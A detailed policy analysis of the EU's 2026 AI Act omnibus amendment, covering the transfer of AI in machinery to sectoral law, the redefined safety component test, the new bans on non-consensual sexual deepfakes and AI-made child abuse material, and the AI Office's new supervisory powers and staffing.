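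Under the amendment, a system that meets the relevant standards or common specifications under the AI Act is presumed to conform with the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI, until standards or common specifications for AI in machinery exist. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) reads this as an option for manufacturers. The presumption helps them show that they meet requirements but does not create any, so it cannot replace a missing delegated act. It is also of limited use at present because most of the AI Act standards are still missing.

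Workers would still have some protection. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires machines to be safe whatever technology they use, and it already has some rules for control systems that learn. Where there are no harmonised standards, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards, and to consider the state of science and technology as well to avoid liability.

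A late act would matter most for problems specific to AI. Suppose the camera system on a robot arm was trained to recognise hands using pictures in which almost nobody wore gloves. The general duty to build a safe machine covers the resulting accidents, but Article 10 of the AI Act would have required the manufacturer to check the pictures beforehand. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues that such checks are necessary because AI is taking over tasks from mechanical guards and human judgement, and its failure can kill. That is a good reason to insist on the deadline, but a weaker argument against the transfer itself, provided that the Commission copies the requirements faithfully.

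### What counts as a safety component

The two-part test for high-risk AI in products, which requires a safety component and an outside assessment, still matters for machinery because the delegated acts will cover only AI that meets it.

The 2024 Act defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. It did not define "safety function". Under the amendment, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The provider determines that purpose, and a component does not qualify merely because it is part of a regulated product.

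Three new paragraphs in Article 6 refine the test:

- Under paragraph 1a, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component.
- Under paragraph 1b, such a system is a safety component after all if its failure would endanger health and safety.
- Paragraph 1c concerns the outside assessment. If a product needs one only because of other risks, such as radio interference that cannot hurt anyone, the AI in it is not high-risk on this route.

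A robot arm that works beside people might use AI to detect when a hand comes too close and stop the arm. The AI system has a safety function because its purpose is to prevent injuries, and its failure would also endanger workers. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment for safety functions based on self-evolving machine learning, so the system would probably be high-risk. But because machinery is now in Section B, the system's maker would follow the Machinery Regulation and the future delegated act.

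A second program in the same arm only optimises the arm's speed, so that it packs more boxes per hour. Its purpose has nothing to do with safety, but paragraph 1b requires asking what happens if it fails. Suppose the collision system detects a hand 50 centimetres away and needs half a second to stop the arm. At half a metre per second, the arm travels at most 25 centimetres in that time and stops short of the hand, but at two metres per second it could travel up to a metre and hit it.

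The optimiser is a safety component if a fault in it could injure someone, even if its maker sells it as a productivity tool. It is not one if a separate controller keeps the arm below a safe speed whatever the optimiser does, because the factory would then only lose some boxes. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to build in an independent speed limit, which also makes the machine safer.

The new definition is narrower than the old one, but probably by less than the Council implied in its note, where it expected the change to "clearly reduce" the number of high-risk systems. Providers can now exclude convenience features with more confidence, but they cannot avoid the rules by describing a dangerous system as a convenience. The definition does narrow the rules for risks to property, since paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety. An optimiser whose failure could wreck a pallet of goods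 but not hurt anyone therefore appears to be exempt.

### Switching off duties that product law already matches

For products that stay in Section A, the amendment offers a more limited remedy for overlap between the AI Act and product law. Under Article 2(13), the Commission can limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act. It can do so only if the product law gives equivalent or higher protection of health, safety or fundamental rights on the same point, and if the limitation does not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection.

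The Commission must adopt the necessary delegated acts by 2 August 2027. Each act must specify which AI systems it covers, which duties it limits and how far. Cyprus had suggested implementing acts and a shorter list of duties, only those in Articles 9 to 15. The change to delegated acts gives Parliament and the Council three months to object, which either can extend to six. A delegated act adopted on the last day allowed might not take effect until February 2028, six months before the duties for Annex I systems begin.

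If the Commission misses this deadline, the AI Act's duties apply in full, so the delay disadvantages manufacturers. For machinery, a delay has the opposite effect.

The power will not remove every overlap. The medical technology industry paper *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by MedTech Europe, mentions software that helps to detect cancer in tissue samples. The maker of this software already has to prove its clinical validity and monitor it after sale. The Commission might be able to limit some of the AI Act's accuracy or quality management rules for such software. But Article 2(13) does not cover Article 72, the AI Act's main article on monitoring after sale. The 2024 Act lets manufacturers combine that monitoring with what product law already requires.

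### Assessment, notified bodies and standards

Under Article 43 as amended, a product's high-risk classification does not affect the manufacturer's choice of assessment procedure. If product law does not require a notified body, adding an AI safety component does not make one compulsory. But the amendment keeps the 2024 restriction on skipping an outside check, so manufacturers mostly cannot use that option in practice until standards or common specifications cover all the AI Act's requirements.

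Notified bodies can apply more simply for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, but only where the product law provides for a joint procedure. A body designated under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act.

The Commission must also ask the standards organisations, without undue delay, for standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and product law together. These must build on cited standards for each law, so the missing AI Act standards will delay them too. The amendment also repeats an existing rule that AI products meeting the requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act.

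### Medical devices may follow

Negotiators also considered exempting medical devices and toys but included neither exemption in the deal, according to Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement*. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* attributes the outcome for medical devices to the Council, which wanted to keep the AI Act's requirements alongside device law.

A separate bill could still move the EU's two regulations on medical devices and diagnostic tests from Section A to Section B as well. The Commission proposed it on 16 December 2025 as part of a reform of both regulations, COM(2025) 1023. *AI in Medicine*, from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, explains that the AI Act's high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to AI devices, although the Commission could add requirements later through delegated or implementing acts. This would give patients a much weaker guarantee than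 the one for machinery, where the Commission must act by a deadline.

Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) made a similar objection to Parliament's attempt to use the AI omnibus to move devices, arguing that AI devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful obligations that go with it. MedTech Europe replies that the risk to a patient is inseparable from the device, so device law should manage it. That argument is convincing when the question is whether cancer software works in general. It is less clear that device law would make the manufacturer check for patient groups that the training data hardly covered, which is a central concern of the AI Act.

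The reform is still under negotiation. Parliament's public health committee has approved changes that largely keep the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* reports that the Council adopted its position on 8 December 2026. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, welcomed parts of that position but warned of lower safety requirements for AI and fewer independent checks. Its members sell such checks, so they have a commercial interest as well as expertise. For now, a company that makes tumour-detection software has to prepare for AI Act duties that begin in August 2028, although the reform may remove them before then.

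## The added ban on AI-made sexual images without consent and child abuse material

The AI omnibus mostly postpones or lightens duties, but it also bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual images or recordings of real people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Neither ban was in the Commission's proposal of November 2025. Parliament and the Council added both, and they have applied since 2 December 2026.

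### How the bans entered a simplification bill

In late December 2025, about five weeks after the Commission presented its proposal, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok gained an image-editing function. Users made large numbers of sexualised images of real women and girls and shared them on the social network X, according to Seck and Maier's *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (2026). Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban to the worldwide outrage that followed.

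EU law already dealt with such images, but mostly after someone had made them. According to Euronews (2026), rules on data protection, image rights, privacy and platform liability could apply, but no single law specifically prohibited the practice. A woman could demand that a website take down a picture of her, but that didn't affect the app that had produced it.

The AI omnibus was a quick way to change this, because Parliament and the Council were already amending the AI Act and wanted to finish by August. Child-protection groups, including the Internet Watch Foundation, had called for a global ban on nudifying apps. Child Helpline International's *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM* describes the bill as an opportunity for that campaign.

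Parliament's political groups were at first divided over an explicit ban, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected by early March, one government warned that an added proposal, apparently this ban, should not delay the omnibus, and said it was waiting for the Council's lawyers to assess whether the proposal could go into the bill. The Council's position of 13 March still included a ban, as Tech Jack Solutions' *European Council Adds AI Nudification Ban to AI Act Proposal* (2026) reports, and so did Parliament's position of 26 March.

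Accounts differ on who should get credit for the ban. Greens/EFA's *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU* (2026) attributes Parliament's version to the group's initiative. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators. Both may be right, since the group could have proposed the ban and McNamara could then have pushed it through the negotiations.

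The digital rights network EDRi objects to the procedure rather than the aim. Its *AI Omnibus deal* points out that the AI Act already has a review mechanism for prohibited practices, and that the legislature instead used a bill presented as technical simplification. The legislature also left other practices legal, such as emotion recognition used on migrants. According to the amendment's preamble, the bans give companies clarity about their obligations and so address "implementation challenges", which sounds like a reason written to justify putting them in this bill. Speed is a better defence, because a separate proposal would have started from nothing and probably taken much longer.

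### The tests for providers and deployers

The bans are in two new points of Article 5. Point (ba) covers realistic images, videos, audio or similar material that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material as defined in a 2011 EU directive, regardless of consent. According to the preamble, this includes wholly synthetic material, so the ban can apply even if no real child appears.

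Both points prohibit putting such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Taken alone, that wording could cover almost any capable image generator. In April, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief from the organisation AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the planned ban but asked for careful limits on its reach and on liability. Article 5(1a) sets such limits. A provider breaks the ban only in one of two cases:

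- making such material is the system's intended purpose;
- the system's design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse that comes to light.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. An advertising agency does not break it if its image generator produces a nude by accident, even if the provider's safeguards are poor. An employee of the agency who gets round the filters to turn a colleague's photograph into a nude without consent is using the system for the prohibited purpose.

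Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that the ban covers anyone who uses an app to make such images. That is probably too broad, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A teenager who uses an app at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph would therefore fall outside the ban, but may still be committing a crime under national law. The ban would still apply to the app's provider.

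### Three products

An app that its maker sells for undressing people in photographs fails the test of purpose, even if it filters out some kinds of request. The preamble leaves room for a tool that makes intimate images of people who have agreed to it, but the provider must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent. A box in which the user declares that the person in the photograph has agreed would hardly be reliable, since the user has a reason to lie. If the maker relabels the app as a tool for trying on swimwear but it still produces nudes on request, it fails the second test instead.

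A general image generator has many lawful uses, so whether the ban covers it depends on the second test. Sexual images of real people are a foreseeable result if the model can draw realistic nudes and users can upload photographs. The provider therefore needs safeguards. The European Union's amending regulation lists examples, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse such requests, checking prompts and finished images, and giving people a way to report abuse. If these work, the provider complies even if one user finds a way round them. But the provider must also correct reported misuse, and it fails to do so if users share a wording that defeats the filter and it leaves that wording working for months.

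An openly released model, which anyone can download and run, is the hardest of the three to judge. Checks on the provider's servers do not protect a copy on someone else's computer, so the protection has to be in the model itself, mainly through the choice of training data and refusal training. If the downloaded model undresses people on request, its provider is in the same position as the maker of an unprotected generator. If it does so only after a third party has retrained it, the original provider's position depends on whether the retraining was a "significant technical modification", which the law does not define. Cheap and easy retraining can greatly change a model's behaviour. Someone who builds the altered model into an undressing app would also be a provider.

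The provider of an open model also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The preamble therefore requires only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider released the system. Withdrawing the download and publishing a safer version might be enough.

It is also unclear how far the bans apply to open models. The bans cover AI systems, and under the 2024 Act a model alone is not a system because it needs other components, such as a user interface. A developer that publishes only the model could argue that it has not put a system on the market. The preamble mentions open-source releases, so the legislature evidently expected the bans to cover at least some of them.

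### How good the safeguards must be

The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. The preamble is more lenient, accepting state-of-the-art measures that demonstrably prevent it or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Suppose users of a popular generator make a million attempts a month to undress real people, and its filters stop 99.9% of them. The filters have sharply reduced the risk, but a thousand images a month still get through, and the people shown in them might dispute that the filters are reliable.

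Providers can't use a harmonised standard to check whether a filter is adequate, because the Commission has requested standards only for the high-risk rules. The state of the art also changes, so a filter that is adequate now may be inadequate in two years.

Providers have difficulty testing their safeguards because they have to try to defeat them, and with child abuse material a successful attempt can itself be a crime. Point (bb) makes an exception where national law recognises a defence for acting legitimately, and the preamble mentions testing for compliance with the ban, as well as police work. Because the defence depends on national law, a test that is lawful in one member state may not be in another. Point (ba) has no such exception for images of adults, but testers can avoid the problem by using photographs of volunteers who have consented.

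### What remains outside the ban

Point (ba) is narrower than the phrase "sexualised deepfake" suggests. It does not cover an image that puts a real woman in a bikini she never wore, because her intimate parts remain covered, unless the image shows sexually explicit activity. It also does not cover a nude image of an invented adult whom nobody could identify.

"Realistic" refers to how the person looks or sounds, not to the setting. The ban covers a lifelike nude of a politician standing on the moon, but not a cartoon of the same politician.

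Consent must be specific to generating or manipulating the material. A person who agreed to pose for a photographer has not agreed to let an AI system create more images of them. Under Article 5(1b), however, a system may edit an existing intimate picture if the edit does not expose more of the body or change the nature of a sexual act. The ban therefore does not cover changes to the background or contrast, apparently even if the picture was leaked. The person shown would have to rely on privacy or criminal law.

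The ban also allows medical uses. Patients can consent to anatomical simulations, for example, and doctors may use such systems to diagnose and treat patients who cannot consent, such as in an emergency.

### Fines and criminal law

Breaches carry the AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher figure for large companies, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €700 million. The limit is the lower figure for small and medium-sized companies. A business that earns €2 million a year from an undressing app could be fined at most €140,000 under the Act, which may deter its owner less than the €35 million maximum would. Authorities can also order the business to withdraw the app.

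The same conduct may be a crime, and the bans do not prevent prosecution. If a fine under the AI Act is criminal in nature, member states must respect the principle that nobody is punished twice for the same offence. Victims also keep their rights under national law to protect their image, privacy and dignity.

### The first days

The ban had no exemption for undressing apps that were already online, so they had to stop serving the EU by 2 December. Providers based outside the EU must also comply if they offer their systems in the EU.

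NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still available that afternoon. The tenth, which was subject to Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. These findings come from research that Green members of the European Parliament commissioned from the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green, compared a ban without enforcement to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

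A check on the ban's first afternoon is weak evidence of how authorities will enforce it over time. But operators had known the date for months, and most evidently did not expect immediate consequences. National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office, and many governments were late in appointing them. When Parliament approved the bans in June, *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) already described their enforcement as unclear. Ireland, where Meta and Google have their European headquarters, set up its AI office only about five months before the ban began.

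The Commission's first step relied on the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, rather than the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, it requested information from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. They must explain how they assess the risk that people find nudification apps through their services, and what they do to prevent it. This may work better than pursuing each operator, because many users reach the apps through these companies. But it is only a request for information, and by early December the Commission had not announced a fine against any provider under the new bans.

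On 2 December, the Commission also published draft guidelines on the bans and invited comments until 8 January 2027. As with the classification of high-risk systems, the final guidance will come late, but unlike the high-risk rules, the bans already apply. The guidelines will not bind the courts.

Some of the trade would continue even under full enforcement. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including about one in six of the women, to sexual deepfakes. That count includes search results whose content may have disappeared or never existed. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 had pages on "gateway" sites, which place a link to an undressing tool beside a politician's portrait or biography.

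The authors want the ban to cover gateway sites, which only link to someone else's tool and so may be neither providers nor deployers. They also want search engines, payment services and web hosts to take responsibility for their part in the business. They note that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing existing images, whereas new rules in the United States and the United Kingdom require removal within 48 hours.

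## Other changes to the AI Act: lighter duties and a stronger AI Office

The AI omnibus also changed about a dozen rules that have little to do with start dates, regulated products or the new bans. Most of these changes make it easier for companies to comply. The largest change makes the European Commission's AI Office the only supervisor of many AI systems, including the best-known chatbots. On several points, Parliament and the Council kept more of the 2024 text than the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have.

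| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal | Law now |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | Companies must take measures to ensure a sufficient level among staff | Commission and governments encourage companies to do so | Companies must take measures to support it, without guaranteeing a level |
| Registration of exempt Annex III systems | Required | Abolished | Required, with less information |
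| Sensitive data for detecting bias | Providers of high-risk systems, if strictly necessary | Providers and deployers of all systems and models, if necessary | Providers and deployers of all systems and models, if strictly necessary |
| Simplified technical documentation | Small and medium-sized firms | Small mid-caps too | Small mid-caps too |
| Simplified quality management | Microenterprises | All small and medium-sized firms | Small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies |
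| Lower cap on fines | Small and medium-sized firms | Small mid-caps too | Small mid-caps too, except for prohibited practices |
| Marking of AI content by existing generators | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
| National sandboxes | By 2 August 2026 | No change | By 2 August 2027 |
| Help for firms that turn a system into a high-risk one | General duty to cooperate | No change | Specific duties, backed by fines |
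| AI Office | Supervises systems built on the same provider's general-purpose model | Sole supervisor of these and of AI in very large platforms | As proposed, plus systems from the same corporate group, with exceptions |

### AI literacy

Article 4 has applied since February 2025 to every company that provides AI or uses it professionally, whatever the level of risk. It originally required companies to take measures to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff, which means knowing enough to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. The Commission wanted to relieve companies of this duty, arguing that a single rule did not suit them all and burdened small firms in particular.

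The adopted law keeps the AI literacy duty but weakens it. Companies must take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The measures must still suit the employees' knowledge and the people the system is used on. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

Suppose an employer gives its recruiters a two-hour course on a CV-screening tool, and several still believe that a score of 80 means an 80% chance of success in the job. Under the 2024 text, an authority could have asked whether the course ensured a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now the employer has probably done enough. The misunderstanding will matter again from December 2027, because anyone who oversees a high-risk tool will then have to be competent to do so.

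### Registering exempt systems

A provider that considers its Annex III system exempt from the high-risk class must write down its reasons and register the system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed to end the registration requirement and keep only the written assessment, which authorities can request. Parliament and the Council kept the registration but removed two items from the form: a short summary of the provider's reasons, and the list of member states where the system is available.

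The entry for the tool that sorts job applications into two folders by experience will list the provider, the tool's purpose and the condition of the exemption the provider relies on, for example that the tool performs a narrow procedural task. It will not include the provider's reasons for treating sorting by experience as narrow and procedural. A rejected applicant can therefore find out that the provider claims an exemption but cannot judge the claim. National authorities can still request the full assessment, but they will no longer be able to see from the database which exempt tools are on sale in their own country.

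### Sensitive data for detecting bias

EU data protection law generally prohibits the processing of especially sensitive data, such as a person's ethnic origin, religion or health. But it is hard to check whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it. The 2024 Act's exception for providers of high-risk systems, now in Article 4a, has therefore been extended to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The data omnibus contains a separate proposal on sensitive data in AI training.

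The newly included companies and authorities may use the data only where strictly necessary, and only to address bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The amending regulation gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits.

Suppose a city uses such a tool for street-trading permits. Applications with a high risk score go to a slow manual check, and traders complain that this happens more often to members of ethnic minorities. The city is a deployer. It may use data on applicants' ethnic origin to test the tool if it meets six conditions:

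1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The city could first submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If the tool ignores names but reacts to the neighbourhood and the type of business, this test may miss the bias, and the city has a case for using real data.
2. The city limits reuse of the data by technical means and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation. It could replace names with codes and keep the key in a separate place.
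3. Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the city documents that access.
4. No other party receives or sees the data. The city cannot send the file to the tool's provider, and on a strict reading it cannot let an outside consultant work on it either.
5. The city deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
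6. The city's records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data could not achieve the same aim.

In a set of 2,000 past applications, for example, the city might find that the tool sent 30% of the 400 from members of ethnic minorities to the manual check (120), and 15% of the other 1,600 (240). The difference does not prove discrimination, because one group may have left out required documents more often. The city can test this by comparing only complete applications. If the gap remains, the city can give the provider the percentages, without revealing anything about individual applicants, and ask for a correction.

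The city may find it harder to obtain the data than to meet the conditions. Permit forms rarely ask about ethnic origin, and Article 4a does not oblige applicants to disclose it. A voluntary survey would leave gaps, and guessing ethnicity from surnames would be unreliable and would probably also count as processing sensitive data. The city may also decide not to test, because Article 4a lets deployers process such data but does not require them to look for bias. Equality law remains their main reason to test.

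### Relief for smaller companies

The 2024 Act made some allowances for small and medium-sized firms, which have fewer than 250 employees. The amendment extends several of them to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown that category but have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. The Commission argues that these companies face similar administrative burdens and should not have to follow the full rules for large companies as soon as they grow.

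Small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps may use a simplified form for the technical documentation of a high-risk system, and notified bodies must accept it. Small and medium-sized firms, not only those with fewer than ten employees, may also meet parts of the quality management requirements in a simplified way. Parliament and the Council excluded firms with partner or linked companies, so a large group cannot benefit through a small subsidiary. Small mid-caps do not get this concession, but their quality management may be proportionate to their size.

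The Commission must first create the form and write guidelines on simplified quality management, and the law sets no deadline for either. A small provider that needs them before December 2027 again depends on the Commission to finish them in time.

The lower cap on fines for smaller companies does not cover prohibited practices. For example, the maximum fine for selling a high-risk hiring tool without the required documentation is €15 million or 3% of turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies, but a company with 500 employees and a turnover of €100 million would face the lower one, €3 million. If the same company sold an app for undressing people in photographs, which is a prohibited practice, the higher figure would apply, so the maximum would be €35 million rather than €7 million. The Commission's proposal would have applied the lower cap to prohibited practices as well.

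Deployers that must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights can now refer to their data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, where it already covers the same point.

### Extra time for marking and for sandboxes

Providers of AI that generates text, images, audio or video must mark its output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect that it is artificial. Providers had to do this immediately for systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026. For systems already on the market before that date, the Commission proposed six more months, but the legislature allowed four, until 2 December 2026.

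Member states now have until 2 August 2027, a year longer than the 2024 text allowed, to set up at least one regulatory sandbox for supervised testing, alone or jointly with other states. The Commission had not proposed this extension, but states that have yet to appoint an authority could hardly have opened a sandbox by the original deadline.

A sandbox gives a company official advice before its product is finished. It can also protect the company from GDPR fines if the data protection authority helps supervise the test and the company follows the authority's guidance. Under the 2024 timetable, the sandboxes would have opened on the day the duties for Annex III systems began. A provider of a hiring tool now has at least four months between the opening of the sandboxes and the start of these duties, which is still a short time to develop, test and correct a product.

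The AI Office may set up an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority access for small firms and small mid-caps. The Commission expects to open it in 2028, after the Annex III duties have started. The amendment also allows more testing of AI in real conditions outside a sandbox, mainly for regulated products.

### When a customer turns a system into a high-risk one

A recruitment agency might configure a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The chatbot was not high-risk before, but this use is, so the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. It then has to document and test a system that another company built.

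The 2024 Act already required the original provider to cooperate and supply the necessary information. The amendment now specifies what this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and the ways in which the system fails;
- targeted technical access, for example for testing and validation.

An original provider that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Neither the list nor the fine was in the Commission's proposal.

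However, the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the chatbot's terms of use could be enough, and a cautious provider has good reason to include one. The agency would then have no right to assistance. The new rules will therefore mainly help firms whose suppliers allow high-risk uses, and some of those suppliers would have provided documents anyway to win the business.

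Under a related rule, companies that supply parts for a high-risk system, such as the AI model inside it, must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and access the provider needs. A breach can now lead to the same fine. The rule exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. Like the rest of Article 25, these rules apply from the same time as the high-risk duties.

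### Which systems the AI Office supervises alone

Article 75 gives the AI Office sole responsibility for two groups of AI systems. The first covers systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or another company in the same corporate group, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on its own models. The second covers AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act. Grok, the chatbot that prompted the ban on nudifying apps, is in this group because it is part of X.

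Parliament and the Council made exceptions to the first group where specialised authorities already exist. National authorities remain responsible for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

The AI Office supervises the provider, but it supervises a deployer only if the deployer is the provider itself or belongs to the same group. If OpenAI sold its own CV-screening tool, the Office would check OpenAI, while national authorities would check the employers using it. If a start-up built a similar tool on OpenAI's model, national authorities would check both the start-up and the employers.

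The Commission argues that a single supervisor avoids conflicting decisions and spares companies from dealing with several authorities. A single supervisor can also use what it learns from supervising the underlying models. While many countries have no working authority, central supervision also means that somebody can at least act against the largest providers. But national authorities lose the power to act themselves. If one of them has good reason to suspect a breach, it can ask the AI Office to investigate. The Office must reply within four months, saying that it will use its powers or explaining why it will not.

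### Inspections, commitments and fines

The Commission's proposal would have let the Commission define most of the AI Office's enforcement powers itself, in an implementing act. Parliament and the Council instead wrote them into Articles 75a to 75d, together with the safeguards for companies. A case can go through these steps:

1. The AI Office asks for information. A company may ignore a simple request, but it must answer a formal decision, and a false answer to either can lead to a fine.
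2. It opens an investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. It can order access to the AI system and explanations of how it works, and require the company to preserve data.
3. It can inspect business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. National authorities must help if the company resists, with the police if necessary.
4. The company can offer commitments to solve the problem. If the AI Office accepts them, they become binding and the case closes. The Office can reopen it if the facts change, the company breaks its promise or the company supplied misleading information.
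5. Otherwise the AI Office sends the company its preliminary findings. It can then adopt a decision that establishes the breach, orders corrections and imposes a fine.

Where national law requires a court order for an inspection, the judge may check whether the planned measures are arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision. It can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

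The AI Office's fines have the same maximums as those of national authorities, but it can fine a company for infringing any applicable provision of the Act, apparently even the softened duty on AI literacy. It can also impose daily penalties to force a company to cooperate or comply. The cap on these penalties is awkwardly worded, but it most plausibly means 5% of average daily income or turnover. A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, or about €27.4 million a day, would pay up to €1.37 million for each day of delay.

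These powers matter before the high-risk rules begin, because the prohibitions and the transparency duties already apply. The power to accept commitments may be the most useful. If a provider agrees to block a certain kind of image within two weeks, the harm can end much sooner than if the provider contests a fine in court for years. But companies might offer commitments mainly to avoid a finding against them. The AI Office must publish its decisions on commitments, so outsiders can at least see what a company promised.

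### Whether the AI Office has the staff

The Commission estimated that the new tasks required 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill with existing staff. That left 38 new posts, the same number that Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July, when the AI Office was expanding to monitor AI companies. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units for compliance and for the most advanced models had 71 people and expected about 40 more posts during 2027, which may largely be the same posts as the 38. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Commission Vice-President Virkkunen told Parliament that the whole Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit.

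Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the Office significantly under-resourced. It cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models, which is more than the Office's entire staff today. The Office was already responsible for this supervision before the amendment.

The type of contract is a problem too. The amendment's preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the Commission planned only five of the 53 posts for officials. The rest were for contract staff and experts on loan from national governments. A recruitment notice from the EU AI Office (2026), with a deadline of 8 September, also sought contract staff. Investigations of large technology companies can last for years, and the Office will lose knowledge of a case when an investigator's contract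 ends.

Outside help will make up for some of this. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts for two years, as ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reports. The AI Office may also hire auditors, ask national authorities to carry out inspections and recover its costs from companies that break the rules. With the planned posts it can probably run a few large investigations at a time. It will struggle more with routine work, which includes complaints, incident reports and, from December 2027, high-risk systems. The law now requires "adequate resources" for the Office but sets no number, leaving that to be decided in the EU's annual budget.

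### What the data protection authorities asked for

Two EU bodies examined the Commission's proposal before Parliament and the Council took their positions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. They adopted the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) on 20 January. It supports the aim of simplification but objects to several of the means. The final law matches many of its requests, but the opinion may not have caused the changes, since others had similar concerns.

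| Subject | Request | Result in the law |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data | Allow use only where "strictly necessary" | Taken up |
| Sensitive data | Limit use outside the high-risk class to sufficiently serious cases, and give examples | Partly: types of bias and an example, but no threshold of seriousness |
| Registration | Keep it for exempt systems | Taken up, with less information |
| Smaller companies | Do not base product safety duties on company size | Not taken up |
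| EU-level sandbox | Involve data protection authorities | Taken up |
| EU-level sandbox | Give the EDPB an advisory role, and observer status on the AI Board | Not taken up |
| AI Office | Make sure national authorities can act if the Office does not | Partly: they can request action |
| AI Office | Specify which general-purpose models trigger its sole responsibility | Partly: exceptions for types of system, not models |
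| AI Office | Exclude the EU institutions' own AI in a binding article | Only in the preamble |
| Fundamental rights bodies | Protect their independence and give them documents without undue delay | Taken up |
| Fundamental rights bodies | Stop market surveillance authorities from judging whether requests are necessary | Not stated |
| AI literacy | Keep companies' duty to ensure a sufficient level | Partly: a weaker duty |
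| High-risk timetable | Consider whether a movable date would undermine legal certainty | Fixed dates instead |
| High-risk timetable | Consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency | Not taken up |

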